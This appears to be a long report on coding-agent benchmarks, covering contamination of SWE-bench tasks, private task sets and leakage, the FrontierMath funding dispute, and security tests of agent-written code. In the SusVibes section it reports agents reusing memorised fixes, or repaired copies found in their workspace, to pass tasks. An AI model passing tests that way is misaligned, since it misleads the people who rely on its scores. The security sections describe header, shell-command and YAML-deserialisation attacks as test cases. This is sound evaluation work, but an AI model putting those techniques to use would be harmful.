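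The closest coding study so far uses matched pairs of tasks but no private code. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) started with 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each one, they looked for another bug fix from the same project that wasn't in any version of SWE-bench. The two fixes had to be less than about a year apart, differ by at most one in the number of files changed, and have bug reports of similar length. They found matches for 199 tasks, then removed every pair in which either report named a file that needed changing, along with one pair whose fixes were for the same bug. That left 100 pairs from ten projects.

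The models saw only the project's name and the bug report, and had to name up to three files that the fix would change. GPT-4.1 was right on 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the tasks paired with them, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 64% and 57%. The 95% range for the gap is −3 to +23 points for GPT-4.1 and −7 to +21 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so neither rules out a gap of zero. With this much variation, a study would need about 350 pairs to have a good chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points.

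Even a clear gap would not have proved that the models remembered the Verified tasks. OpenAI's screeners chose those tasks partly for their clear descriptions, and a clear report makes the faulty file easier to guess. A gap of zero wouldn't have ruled out memory, because the partner fixes are also public and the models may have seen them. The study can therefore detect only extra exposure to the benchmark's own tasks. Yang and colleagues also asked the models to reproduce lines of the fix, but they drew no conclusion because their scoring program failed its own accuracy check.

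Scale AI already has most of what a better study would need. The 858 held-out tasks mirror the public ones in design and come from the same kinds of project, with the same licences. At a pass rate of 60%, random variation in the choice of tasks would shift the gap between the two parts by less than 5 points either way. The choice of 11 projects for one part and 12 for the other would add more variation, but this largely cancels out when an older and a newer model are both tested on both parts. Publishing two average scores per model would reveal very little about the tasks.

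### Real-SWE and Ramp SWE-Bench

Newer benchmarks use company code that has no public counterpart. *Introducing Real-SWE* (Specific Labs, September 2026) describes ten tasks from codebases that Specific Labs licensed from businesses. The codebases include those of an event-invitation app with more than 200,000 users and a consumer finance service. Eight agents tried each task eight times, for a total of 640 runs. Each model ran in a harness that engineers would use at work, such as Claude Code or Codex.

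In one task, a billing service sends out every invoice without tax. Some of the businesses on the platform set their own rate, others want a tax provider to calculate it from the buyer's address, and a few collect no tax. The agent has to add the right tax in each case, charge exempt customers no tax, report any address the provider rejects while still letting the invoice go out, and file each completed sale. Much of the difficulty comes from the company's own rules, which open-source training data would not contain.

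Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 33.8% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 31.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lowest, at 16.2%. The same models score much higher on some public benchmarks, but this doesn't prove that they memorized the public tasks, because hard tasks produce low scores even when they have been published. Grok 4.6, for example, scored 23.8% here and only 20.3% on the public Terminal-Bench 4.

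Specific Labs has a stake in the comparison. It chose the codebases and set the tasks, and it argued in its announcement that expert-written and synthetic tasks aren't the work companies need done. A low score for the best agents supports that argument. Ramp, the company behind Ramp SWE-Bench (June 2026), has a more direct stake because it offers its own coding agent, Inspect. Customers can choose which model Inspect uses, so Ramp has little reason to favour one model, but it would gain from a test on which its own harness did well.

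Ten tasks is also a very small sample. Fable 5.1's 38.8% comes from 31 successes in 80 runs, and as with SWE-Marathon, its precision depends on how often repeated runs of the same task agree. If all 80 runs were independent, the standard error would be 5.4 points. If instead every run of a task gave the same result, an agent that solved four of the ten tasks would score 40%, and the 95% range for its true pass rate on similar tasks would be 12% to 74%. The actual uncertainty is somewhere between these two cases.

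Each task is worth 10 points, so Fable 5.1's 5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra equals half a task, and a single faulty test could reverse it. Comparing the agents task by task helps only a little, because under a simple sign test, one agent would have to do better on at least six of the ten tasks and worse on none before chance became an unlikely explanation. With 100 tasks, the margin of error would shrink to at most about 10 points either way.

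## Who keeps the private tasks, and who can check the scores

Nobody outside Specific Labs can rerun Real-SWE, because the businesses that own the code don't publish it. Readers have to trust Specific Labs' tests and its count of the passes. Keeping any task set private prevents models from memorising the answers from a public copy, but it also means outsiders can't check the scores. How much readers have to take on trust depends on who keeps the tasks and what they publish besides a ranking.

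### Reasons for keeping tasks private

After auditing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that any benchmark built from public material risks contamination, and that solutions posted online can also end up in training data. It promised to keep investing in "original, privately authored benchmarks" and asked companies and universities to do the same. It cited GDPval, its own test of professional work, for which specialists wrote the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. OpenAI acknowledged that this takes a lot of resources.

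After auditing SWE-Bench Pro in July, OpenAI called for tasks that experienced developers write to test models. This time its main concern was fairness. Contributors often work out what they want in long exchanges with maintainers, so the bug report, the merged code and the tests don't always match. This is a reason to write original tasks, but they can still be public, as DeepSWE's are.

The first 150 tasks in Cognition's FrontierCode took maintainers more than 40 hours each, or over 6,000 hours in total, which is about three years of full-time work. A leak could spoil all of that work, so Lu and colleagues had no plans to publish the tasks, but offered to run the evaluation for every model developer. The offer makes it harder for Cognition to leave out a strong rival, but it doesn't help a developer find out why its model failed unless Cognition also shows the developer the task and the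 rubric.

Withholding the tasks also may not keep their solutions out of a model's training data. Many of the tasks, like those in the held-out part of SWE-Bench Pro, come from changes already merged into public projects.

### Ganhotra's audit trail

Ganhotra would allow private tasks but wants every published score to follow one rule: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail should record how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the keeper did to limit leakage, and how uncertain the score is. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the keeper should publish a separate score for each part. Companies' internal benchmarks would have to meet the same standard.

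Some companies publish scores from their own coding benchmarks, and Ganhotra points out that nobody outside these companies can check any of the numbers. When OpenAI reported GPT-5.5's score on its internal Expert-SWE benchmark, it gave no results for other companies' models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7 with results from an internal test of autonomous coding and compared them only with those of its own previous model. Cursor led its May 2026 announcement of Composer 2.5 with scores on "CursorBench v3.1 (Harder Tasks)".

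Publishing just the number of tasks in Expert-SWE would help readers judge its scores, and OpenAI could do so without revealing anything about the tasks themselves. GPT-5.5 scored 4.6 points higher than GPT-5.4 on the benchmark. If the two runs were independent and the benchmark has 100 tasks, the standard error of that gain is 6.4 points, so chance could easily explain it. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error is 2 points and the gain is probably real.

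Most of Ganhotra's other items are just as safe to publish, except the list of unstated details that the tests require, since naming a function that a test expects would reveal part of the task. A keeper could publish the number of tasks with such requirements, or let an outside reviewer read them under a confidentiality agreement and report the findings. Ganhotra also criticises OpenAI for publishing the conclusions of its audits of the two public benchmarks without saying which tasks it had judged broken. Because the benchmarks were already public, there was little reason to keep that list secret, and publishing it would have let other researchers rescore models on the tasks that OpenAI considered sound.

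Public tasks allow much stronger checks than Expert-SWE, whose scores outsiders cannot reproduce. To test its own set-up, CAIS ran GPT-5.4 in Codex on SWE-Bench Pro and reproduced the score OpenAI reported. In the process, it found faults in the evaluation software and contributed fixes.

### How private tasks leak

A task can leak before any model attempts it. The engineer who writes it may also write training exercises for a model developer and use the same idea twice. Datacurve, for example, builds both benchmarks and training data. A business that licenses its code to a benchmark's keeper may also sell that code for training. Contracts can forbid both practices, but the keeper is unlikely to notice if a former contractor reuses a task.

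Canary strings help keep exact copies of the tasks out of training data. The keeper puts a unique piece of random text in every file, and developers remove any document that contains it. If a model can complete the string, it has probably seen one of the files. OpenAI recommends canary strings, along with password protection for any dataset posted online. But canary strings depend on developers filtering their data strictly, and they don't help if someone has rewritten a task without the string.

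Testing a closed model sends much of the task to the model's developer. The model runs on the developer's servers, so the harness has to send the instructions, every file the agent reads and the output of every command. By the end of a long run, the developer has received most of what it would need to reconstruct the task, as well as the agent's attempted solution.

The keeper of a benchmark can withhold the hidden tests and the reference solution. In FrontierCS 2, Mang and colleagues put the agent and the judge in separate sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. The agent's sandbox can reach only a small program called the driver, which forwards the agent's requests to the model and its patches to the judge. The judge holds the grading program, the final test cases and the original authors' code. This prevents the agent from reading the answers, but the model's developer still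 receives whatever the agent sends to the model.

A no-retention agreement requires the developer to delete the prompts and outputs after the run, but the keeper usually can't verify the deletion. Running the model on the keeper's own computers would be safer, and anyone with enough hardware can do this for models whose weights are public. The developer of a closed model is unlikely to hand over its weights, but the two sides could use a sealed environment that prevents the developer from reading the tasks and the keeper from copying the model. This takes more work to set up, and both sides have to trust the environment's design.

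The keeper's own logs are another risk. They contain the prompts, the code and sometimes the grader's output, and the keeper needs them to find shortcuts that agents took. Publishing the logs would let outsiders check the scores but would also reveal the tasks. Epoch AI has this problem with FrontierMath, its collection of difficult mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, readers can open the logs for the public problems to see how the evaluation works, but the headline scores come from the private ones.

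Scores also leak information. In *Fostering Coopetition While Plugging Leaks*, Lin, Campos and colleagues (2022) warn that every submission to the leaderboards for MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset for testing search engines, reveals something about the hidden test set. They contrast leaderboards with TREC, a series of search evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1992. Teams in TREC submit their results before they see how the others did, while teams on a leaderboard can study the latest scores before their next attempt.

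Keepers can limit the number of submissions or, as with the Ladder mechanism, how much each score reveals. FrontierCS 2 limits feedback within a run by testing only the agent's final patch on the hidden cases. A developer could still enter many versions of an agent, so the keeper also needs to limit entries. Cognition's launch announcement for FrontierCode doesn't mention such a limit, and Cognition can test its own models as often as it likes.

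None of these safeguards lasts forever, so a keeper can plan to retire tasks and publish them. Outsiders could then check the old scores, but they would need evidence that the keeper hadn't changed the tasks since the scoring. The check would also come too late for anyone who had already bought a product because of those scores.

A cryptographic hash can provide that evidence. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The keeper publishes the hash of each task file at the start and the file itself when the task is retired. Anyone can then recompute the hash and check that it matches. It's best to add secret random text to each file before hashing it, so that nobody can confirm a guess at a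 short task by hashing the guess.

A matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed. The task could still be unfair, or a developer could have seen it. A keeper that repairs a task should publish a new hash and list the repair, so that readers don't confuse scores from the two versions.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-documented dispute over a private benchmark concerns FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024, when leading models solved less than 2% of it. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored just over 25%. According to Fortune (2025), it then came out that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. An Epoch AI contractor complained publicly that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not been told about the funding, and an associate director of Epoch AI apologised.

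Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of its contract with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It could read the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a planned holdout of 50 problems. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did allow Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI admits it should have done so more systematically.

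OpenAI therefore had the answers to a test on which it was announcing a record, while its competitors didn't. In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI described a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI wouldn't train on the material. Another commenter urged Epoch AI to get that in writing. Even with a written agreement not to train on the problems, a developer could still use them to choose between versions of a model, which would inflate the score.

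The holdout was supposed to allow an independent check, but Epoch AI published these terms while still finalising it, and so couldn't have used it to check the o3 result. The design was also weaker than a fully private set, because a developer with the 50 problem statements could hire mathematicians to solve them or train on similar problems.

Epoch AI made a stronger holdout for Tier 4, a later group of research-level problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, while Epoch AI kept the other 20 problems and their solutions to itself. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once in two runs, and five of those were in the held-out group. It therefore solved 25% of the held-out problems and 11% of the problems OpenAI had. If access had raised the score much, the model should have done better on the problems OpenAI had. But eight successes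 are very few, and if the two groups were equally difficult and access had no effect, at least five of the eight would fall in the held-out group about 18% of the time.

This result offers some reassurance about GPT-5 Pro's Tier 4 score, but it can't settle what happened with o3 on the earlier problems. It also shows how useful a holdout can be, since Epoch AI could publish the comparison without revealing any problems.

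Secrecy also made errors in FrontierMath harder to find. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Some of the problems had been in use for a year and a half, but few outsiders had been able to check them. By contrast, Kim found four failing reference solutions in DeepSWE within five days of its release. Publication doesn't guarantee an early audit, though. SWE-bench Verified was public for 18 months before OpenAI reported how many of its hardest tasks were faulty.

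### Keepers with something to sell

Cognition keeps FrontierCode while selling Devin and training its own coding models. The scores show no sign that it has favoured its own products. Its SWE-2 model did poorly on version 2.0, and Cognition named rivals' models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, among those with the best scores for their cost.

A company can still unintentionally bias a benchmark toward its own models by testing for the kind of code it already trains them to write. Cognition says it designed version 2.0 around weaknesses it had noticed while building Devin, including models' failure to infer what users want and to respect unstated limits. The same experience presumably guides the training of its own models.

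Epoch AI takes its scores for FrontierCode 1.1 from Cognition's leaderboard, so agreement between the two sites is no evidence that the scores are right. Artificial Analysis has run version 2.0 itself, which provides an independent check on the agents' results, though the check still relies on Cognition's tasks and rubrics.

Selling training data to model developers creates a similar conflict, because the seller gains customers if its benchmark exposes a weakness that its data can fix. Ownership can also create a conflict. In June 2025, Meta agreed to buy a 49% stake in Scale AI, which keeps the private parts of SWE-Bench Pro and tests Meta's Muse models on them alongside competing models. Readers should be able to find this information next to the scores, although it isn't evidence that any score is wrong.

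Developers can also benefit when a public benchmark is retired. The Decoder noted a possible strategic motive when OpenAI rejected Verified, because contamination can inflate the scores of rivals, especially open-source models, and OpenAI was building its own private tests. OpenAI's criticism of Verified holds up regardless of the motive, because it published examples that anyone can check and other researchers found many of the same faults. The scores on its private replacements lack both public examples and independent confirmation.

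### Comparing possible keepers

Each kind of keeper has a different weakness:

| Keeper | Independence | Cost | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Low, because it grades its own models | Small compared with training | Usually nothing |
| Vendor of agents or data | Depends on what it sells and who owns it | Paid for by sales and publicity | Whatever the vendor publishes |
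| University group | Often high, but funding can create ties | Hard to meet for repeated runs | Usually the methods, often the code |
| Government institute | No product to sell, but political pressure is possible | Public money | Depends on secrecy rules |
| User's own company | High, unless it builds agents | Staff time to write and review tasks | Nothing, but the company can check everything |

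University groups have the best record of letting others examine their work, but they often can't afford to test every new model. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed a full run by SWE-bench's maintainers because the scores weren't reported by the model developers, but noted that the official leaderboard is rarely updated. University projects may also have commercial ties. Most of the people behind FrontierCS 2 work at universities, but two of its authors work at Scale AI and one of its advisers works at NVIDIA.

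No government institute keeps any of the best-known coding benchmarks. TREC shows that a government institute can run an evaluation for decades with many competitors, and a government body may find it easier than a university to negotiate no-retention terms with developers. It would still need staff who can write and repair software tasks, and outsiders would need a way to audit its work.

A company choosing an agent for its own programmers doesn't need the public to trust its results. It can build tasks from its past code changes, as Rajendhran describes for Superconductor, which sells a workspace for coding agents. The agents receive specifications inferred from changes the team has already merged, but not the original code. The company can read every solution, and Superconductor found a suspicious one from Composer 2.5 in a regular audit of its own results. A benchmark like this is probably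 the best evidence a buyer can get about its own codebase, if there are enough tasks, but it's of little use to anyone else. Superconductor also has an interest in recommending the method, because it offers to make such benchmarks for customers.

### Publishing a sample

A benchmark's keeper can publish some tasks and withhold the rest. *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, from November 2026, has 100 tasks written by practising engineers for 87 open-source projects. It releases 24 with their graders and results and keeps the other 76 private. Before release, each reference solution had to earn full marks, and both the unmodified project and a change with no effect had to score zero. Nearly half the tasks also come with control patches, including correct alternative solutions and deliberate attempts to cheat. The grader has to classify each of these patches correctly. Outsiders can repeat these checks on the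 public tasks.

If the keeper chose the sample at random, outsiders can also use the results to draw conclusions about the private tasks. For example, if they examine all 24 and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that no more than 10 of the 100 tasks are broken. But if the keeper published the tasks it thought were best, outsiders can't conclude anything about the rest. One remedy is to publish hashes of all the tasks first and then let a public lottery decide which ones to release.

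Even a small random sample can reveal widespread errors in a benchmark. FrontierMath now has 12 public problems and 326 private ones. In the original set, 42% of the problems had errors, so a random sample of 12 would have contained about five faulty problems on average, with less than a 1 in 600 chance of containing none. Checking each problem would still have taken someone hours or days.

Comparing a model's scores on the public and private tasks can also reveal memorisation, but this takes far more tasks than checking for faults does. With 24 public and 76 private tasks, and a model that passes about 60% overall, the gap between the two scores would have to exceed 22 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* gives partial credit, which may make its scores somewhat more precise.

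FrontierCS 2 should eventually allow a better comparison. Besides its 48 announced tasks, it has a private set of more than 100. In October 2026, Mang and colleagues said only that they would announce that set in the future, and gave no scores for it. With 100 private tasks and a pass rate near 50%, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap of about 17 points between the two sets. Few models have had a chance to train on the 48 tasks yet because they are new, so scoring current models on both sets now would show how much the sets differ in difficulty.

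## Experiments on the security of agent-written code

Audited tasks, strict rubrics and private task sets make it harder for an agent to pass without doing the work. But code can do everything a task asks and still let an attacker in. Functional tests can miss these flaws because they try the inputs developers expect, and attackers look for unexpected ones. General coding benchmarks mostly don't test security, although FrontierCode 2.0 includes some security patches.

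*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes a task in which a model must write a JavaScript function that stores a user's value in an HTTP header, one of the lines of information that a web server sends ahead of a page. A line break marks the end of a header. The open model Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote a function that passed the functional tests but stores whatever it receives. If an attacker supplies a value containing a line break, the text after the break becomes a new header of the attacker's choosing. All five of the model's attempts had this flaw. Across four open models, 29.2% of the working solutions to the benchmark's tasks failed its security tests.

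A defence can also break the program. When the researchers gave the same model descriptions of relevant weaknesses, its code blocked line breaks, but in four of five attempts it also rejected valid lists of languages such as "en-US, en;q=0.9". A function that rejects all input would be secure but useless, so most of these benchmarks report a functional-and-secure rate, the share of tasks whose solution passes both functional and security tests.

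### Three ways to judge whether code is secure

The header flaw is CWE-113 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software vulnerability types, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. A CWE number identifies a type of mistake, while a CVE number identifies one known vulnerability in one product. Benchmark designers use the CWE list to decide which mistakes to cover and CVE records to find real cases.

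The most direct security test replays a known attack against the running program. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a service that runs the Linux command `mount` on paths that users have stored. If the program joins the command and the paths into one string and passes it to a shell, a semicolon in a path ends the command and starts another. The test stores a path such as `/data; echo` followed by a marker word, asks the service to mount it, and checks whether the injected command ran. Four of six agents wrote programs that supplied the paths as a separate list of arguments, so no shell interpreted the semicolon. The other two agents' programs built the string, and they passed the same 12 functional tests but failed the security tests.

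Replaying an attack shows clearly whether the code resists it, however the agent wrote the defence, but it tests only for the flaw the attack's author had in mind. A static scanner can check for many more flaws, because it reads the code without running it and searches for patterns that often accompany them. *SEEK* (2026) describes two benchmarks that rely on scanners: CodeGuard+, which uses CodeQL, and CyberSecEval, which uses rules for Semgrep and Weggli.

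Scanners raise many false alarms. In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) inspected 120 pieces of agent-written code that Semgrep had flagged. They judged 11.4% vulnerable, 39.0% risky under certain conditions, and the remaining half harmless. Scanners are therefore good for choosing code to review, but not for counting vulnerabilities.

Language models can also judge security, but they make different kinds of errors. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) examined verdicts from the DualGauge benchmark, which runs the code and has GPT-4o judge the results. In two tasks, the code had not run properly, but GPT-4o read it and passed it on every security test. In another, a program for calculating Fibonacci numbers received an enormous input and ran until the harness stopped it after 60 seconds. GPT-4o still passed it on a test meant to catch endless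 loops. Farinha didn't check all the passes, so the overall error rate is unknown.

### From code completions to whole features

In an early and much-cited 2021 study, Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, which at the time completed code as a programmer typed. They chose situations where security mattered and found that about 40% of the completions were vulnerable, according to both Wu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. The study used CodeQL and manual inspection, and did not test whether the code worked. It is useful history, but provides little evidence about agents that can read a whole project and run what they write.

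*BAXBENCH* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tested complete programs rather than snippets. Its 392 tasks, which combine 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks, ask for the backend of a web application, the part that runs on the server and answers requests from unknown users. A grader first checks that the backend works and then attacks it. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, produced working code 62% of the time, and attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs.

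Farinha cites published BaxBench results in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote code that was both functional and secure 56.1% of the time. The benchmark covers only 13 types of weakness, with one to four security tests per application. It also has the agent write each application from scratch, while most programmers work on existing code.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SusVibes to cover that kind of work. "Vibe coding" means describing the software one wants and accepting the agent's code with little review. SusVibes has 186 tasks from Python projects, covering 79 types of weakness. Zhao and colleagues looked for features that a person had written with a vulnerability that was later fixed. They removed the feature, asked an agent to write it again, and ran the tests that came with the fix. People reviewed these tests and revised those that accepted only the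 original developers' design.

One task is to write the Django function that checks a password. Some accounts have no usable password, and for these the agent's code returned "no" immediately. That is the right answer, so the code passed the functional tests. Django's secure version runs a slow calculation first, so that every failed login takes about the same time. With the agent's version, an attacker could time the replies and work out which usernames exist.

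In the original experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 in the SWE-agent harness produced working code most often, passing the functional tests on 57.0% of tasks. It passed both the functional and security tests on 11.8% of tasks, and no agent did so on more than 12.9%.

Newer scores come from Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for coding agents and runs its own SusVibes leaderboard. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code passed the functional tests on 87.2% of tasks and both the functional and the security tests on 37.4%. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports 82.1% and 34.1% for GPT-6 Astra in Codex. The leaderboard leaves out tasks whose security tests require details an agent could hardly guess.

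These scores also exclude solutions that a model appears to have remembered. Endor Labs looks for signs such as a long comment copied exactly from the real fix, or a CVE number that wasn't in the prompt. It then counts the task as a failure, which changes the ranking:

| Model in Claude Code | Functional and secure, memorised fixes counted | Memorised fixes treated as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.3% | 37.4% |
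| Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 32.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 31.8% | 19.6% |

If the company's checks caught every remembered fix, a model's rate without memory lies between its values in the two columns, since it might have solved some of those tasks anyway. The ranges for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 overlap, so the results don't show which writes safer code.

*Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026), an earlier audit by the company, shows how much these adjustments matter. It reports 182 confirmed cases of agents using an existing fix, including 137 in which the agent remembered the fix from training. In six cases, agents found a repaired copy of the code in their workspace. The audit also found grading errors. For some tasks, the grader only checked that the number of failed tests was within an allowance. On one task from the image library Pillow, it accepted a patch that failed two tests, including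 the security test.

SecureVibeBench, the benchmark from Chen and colleagues, starts from the code just before a flaw was introduced, whereas SusVibes starts from the code just before the fix, which may be much later. To find the change that introduced the flaw, Chen and colleagues picked candidates with a quick analysis of the project's history, then ran the known attack on the code before and after each one. If the attack worked only afterwards, that change had introduced the flaw. The agent gets the code from before the change and a description of what the human programmer was trying to do.

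This search reduced 4,993 vulnerabilities to 105 tasks, all involving memory errors in C or C++. The best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in SWE-agent, wrote working code for 46.7% of the tasks and working, secure code for 23.8%. To count as secure, a solution had to resist the replayed attack and raise no new Semgrep warnings, so false alarms may have lowered the 23.8% rate slightly. On average, only 4.9% of solutions worked and resisted the attack but raised a new warning. The models date from 2025, so the scores are not current.

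### How the Last Secure Code Benchmark works

Wu and colleagues released the Last Secure Code Benchmark in October 2026. It covers seven programming languages and 24 types of weakness, including 21 of the 25 that MITRE ranked most dangerous in 2025. Of its 150 vulnerabilities, 115 come from public CVE records. Five security experts built the other 35 as Java applications, using flaws from their own companies' code.

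Each vulnerability becomes three tasks, in which the agent writes missing code from a specification. The function task removes the functions that contained the flaw, with a median of 94 lines to write. The file task removes every file that the fix changed, with a median of 480 lines to write. The repository task removes a larger part of the project, or all of it in 68 cases, with a median of 2,480 lines to write.

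The specifications describe what the code should do but omit security. A language model without access to the fix drafted them from the vulnerable project and its tests. A second agent, which had access to the fix, then rewrote any sentence that revealed it or required the flaw. The experts checked the results sentence by sentence. The researchers also removed compiled copies of the missing code, the project's history and anything else that contained the answer, and they cut the agents' network access.

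The tests needed more work, because many of those that came with the public vulnerabilities didn't test behaviour at all. They searched the source code for a keyword or an error message, so an agent could pass by writing the right words in a comment. The experts rewrote both sets of tests with help from an agent, and the team then used four control programs to catch bad ones:

| Control program | Functional tests | Security tests |
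|---|---|---|
| Original vulnerable code | Must pass | Must fail |
| Code with the fix | Must pass | Must pass |
| Vulnerable code with the fix pasted in as comments | No requirement | Must fail |
| Task with nothing added | Must fail | Must fail |

The last control, doing nothing, should have failed both sets of tests. In eight tasks it passed at least one set, mostly because a service that can't start can't be attacked. For the same reason, a benchmark shouldn't use the security tests alone as its main score. The researchers dropped the vulnerabilities concerned.

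### Working code, mostly vulnerable

Wu and colleagues gave six agents one attempt at each of the 450 tasks, at the models' highest reasoning settings. GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex and the others in Claude Code.

| Model | Functional | Functional and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% |
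| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% |

The functional pass rate barely predicts which model writes secure code. Kimi K3 had the highest functional rate and the lowest functional-and-secure rate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed far more often than the others, but when its code worked, it was secure about as often as GLM-5.3's. The top two models differ by 0.4 points, or two tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

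No model was consistent, either. Claude Fable 5 secured 57 of the 150 vulnerabilities in at least one of the three tasks but only 18 in all three. Avoiding a flaw in one task is therefore weak evidence that it will avoid the same flaw in a slightly different one.

For 198 of the 450 tasks, at least one of the six models produced a working, secure solution. Fable 5 did so for 113. Wu and colleagues suggest having a second model review the first one's code. That could help, but the figure of 198 depends on choosing the right model for each task after seeing the security results, which a user would not have.

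### Weaknesses, scope and number of turns

The type of weakness made more difference than the choice of model. These rates combine all six:

| Type of weakness | Vulnerabilities | Functional and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 34.3% |
| Paths and files | 24 | 24.3% |
| Injection | 40 | 23.9% |
| Deserialization (turning stored data back into objects) | 7 | 19.0% |
| Access control | 24 | 18.3% |
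| Input validation and limits | 16 | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | 8 | 0.7% |

The last row represents one success in 144 attempts. Server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch something it shouldn't, had three successes in 126 attempts. The groups are small, but a few unlucky runs can't explain results this close to zero.

Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to where a programmer would have to look to see the danger. An agent can often prevent a memory error with a check inside the code it is writing. In one task from the image library libheif, the program follows references from one image to another and crashes if it tries to read from an empty list of references. Five models checked for an empty list, as a careful programmer would in any loop. GPT-5.6 Sol took the first item without checking, and its program crashed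 on every malformed image.

To avoid exposing information, an agent has to know what the data is for. One task, from syft, a tool that lists the components of software, is to write a nine-line structure that holds a key and its password. Labels on the structure determine whether each field appears in the program's output. All six models copied the labels from neighbouring structures, so syft printed the password in reports that its users publish. The secure version differs in only two labels, but the surrounding code has no pattern for the agent to follow.

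The rate also varied widely between types of injection. Agents wrote working, secure code in 34.7% of attempts when the danger was an injected operating-system command, as in the mount service, and in 4.9% when the danger was that the program would run an attacker's code.

Larger tasks reduced the functional rate but did not make the working code less secure. The table shows averages for the six models:

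| Scope | Functional | Functional and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | 93% | 22% | 23% |
| File | 88% | 19% | 22% |
| Repository | 80% | 23% | 28% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to recreate the old design, including its flaw, while an agent building a whole module can choose a safer design. The evidence is mixed. They say the share of solutions that were both functional and secure stayed flat or rose from function to repository tasks for every model, but in their own figures it fell for three of the six. DeepSeek-V4-Pro dropped from 22.7% to 16.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol had by far the largest rise, from 20.0% to 30.7%.

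Taking more turns didn't help much. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest turns and had the highest functional-and-secure rate, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 took about twice as many and did worse. That comparison is weak evidence by itself because the models differ in many other ways. Within one model and scope, secure solutions usually took about as many turns as vulnerable ones, which is stronger evidence. The exceptions were Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, which took markedly more turns on their secure repository solutions. The agents may have spent their extra turns on the wrong checks, as Kimi K3 did in the next example.

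### Choosing a YAML parser

One of the Java tasks is to rebuild a service that imports and exports configuration settings. A user uploads a ZIP archive of files in YAML, a text format in which a setting might read `timeout: 30`. The specification requires the service to parse each file "as YAML into a mapping" (a set of names and values), but the agent chooses how to do this.

SnakeYAML, the Java library in this project, offers more than one way to do it. Kimi K3 used the default:

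```
new Yaml().load(text)
```

YAML files can contain tags that specify what type of object the parser should create. With this default, a tag can name almost any Java class, and the parser will create an object of that class. A tag for `java.io.FileWriter` creates an object that opens a file for writing. If an attacker uploads a settings file with that tag, just reading it can make the server create another file. Other classes can make the server contact an outside address.

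Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the parser a restricted constructor, the part that turns text into objects. In simplified form:

```
new Yaml(new SafeConstructor()).load(text)
```

`SafeConstructor` rejects tags that name arbitrary classes but still reads ordinary settings. The program turns `timeout: 30` into the same mapping with or without it, so both versions pass all 14 functional tests. The four security tests upload files with dangerous tags, then check whether the server created a marker file or contacted an address the grader controls. Kimi K3's program failed all four.

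Kimi K3 wrote its own test program, found and fixed a bug that would have reported success on a corrupt archive, and finished with 33 passing checks, but none of them used a malicious file. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 chose the same default parser and failed the same tests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also chose that parser and failed those tests, but its code called a method that doesn't exist and never compiled.

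This example is good evidence of a gap in the agents' work because the secure choice takes one extra argument and doesn't break anything in the specification. A reviewer who knew SnakeYAML would probably spot the problem at once, but a user who checked only that the import worked would miss it.

### Asking for secure code

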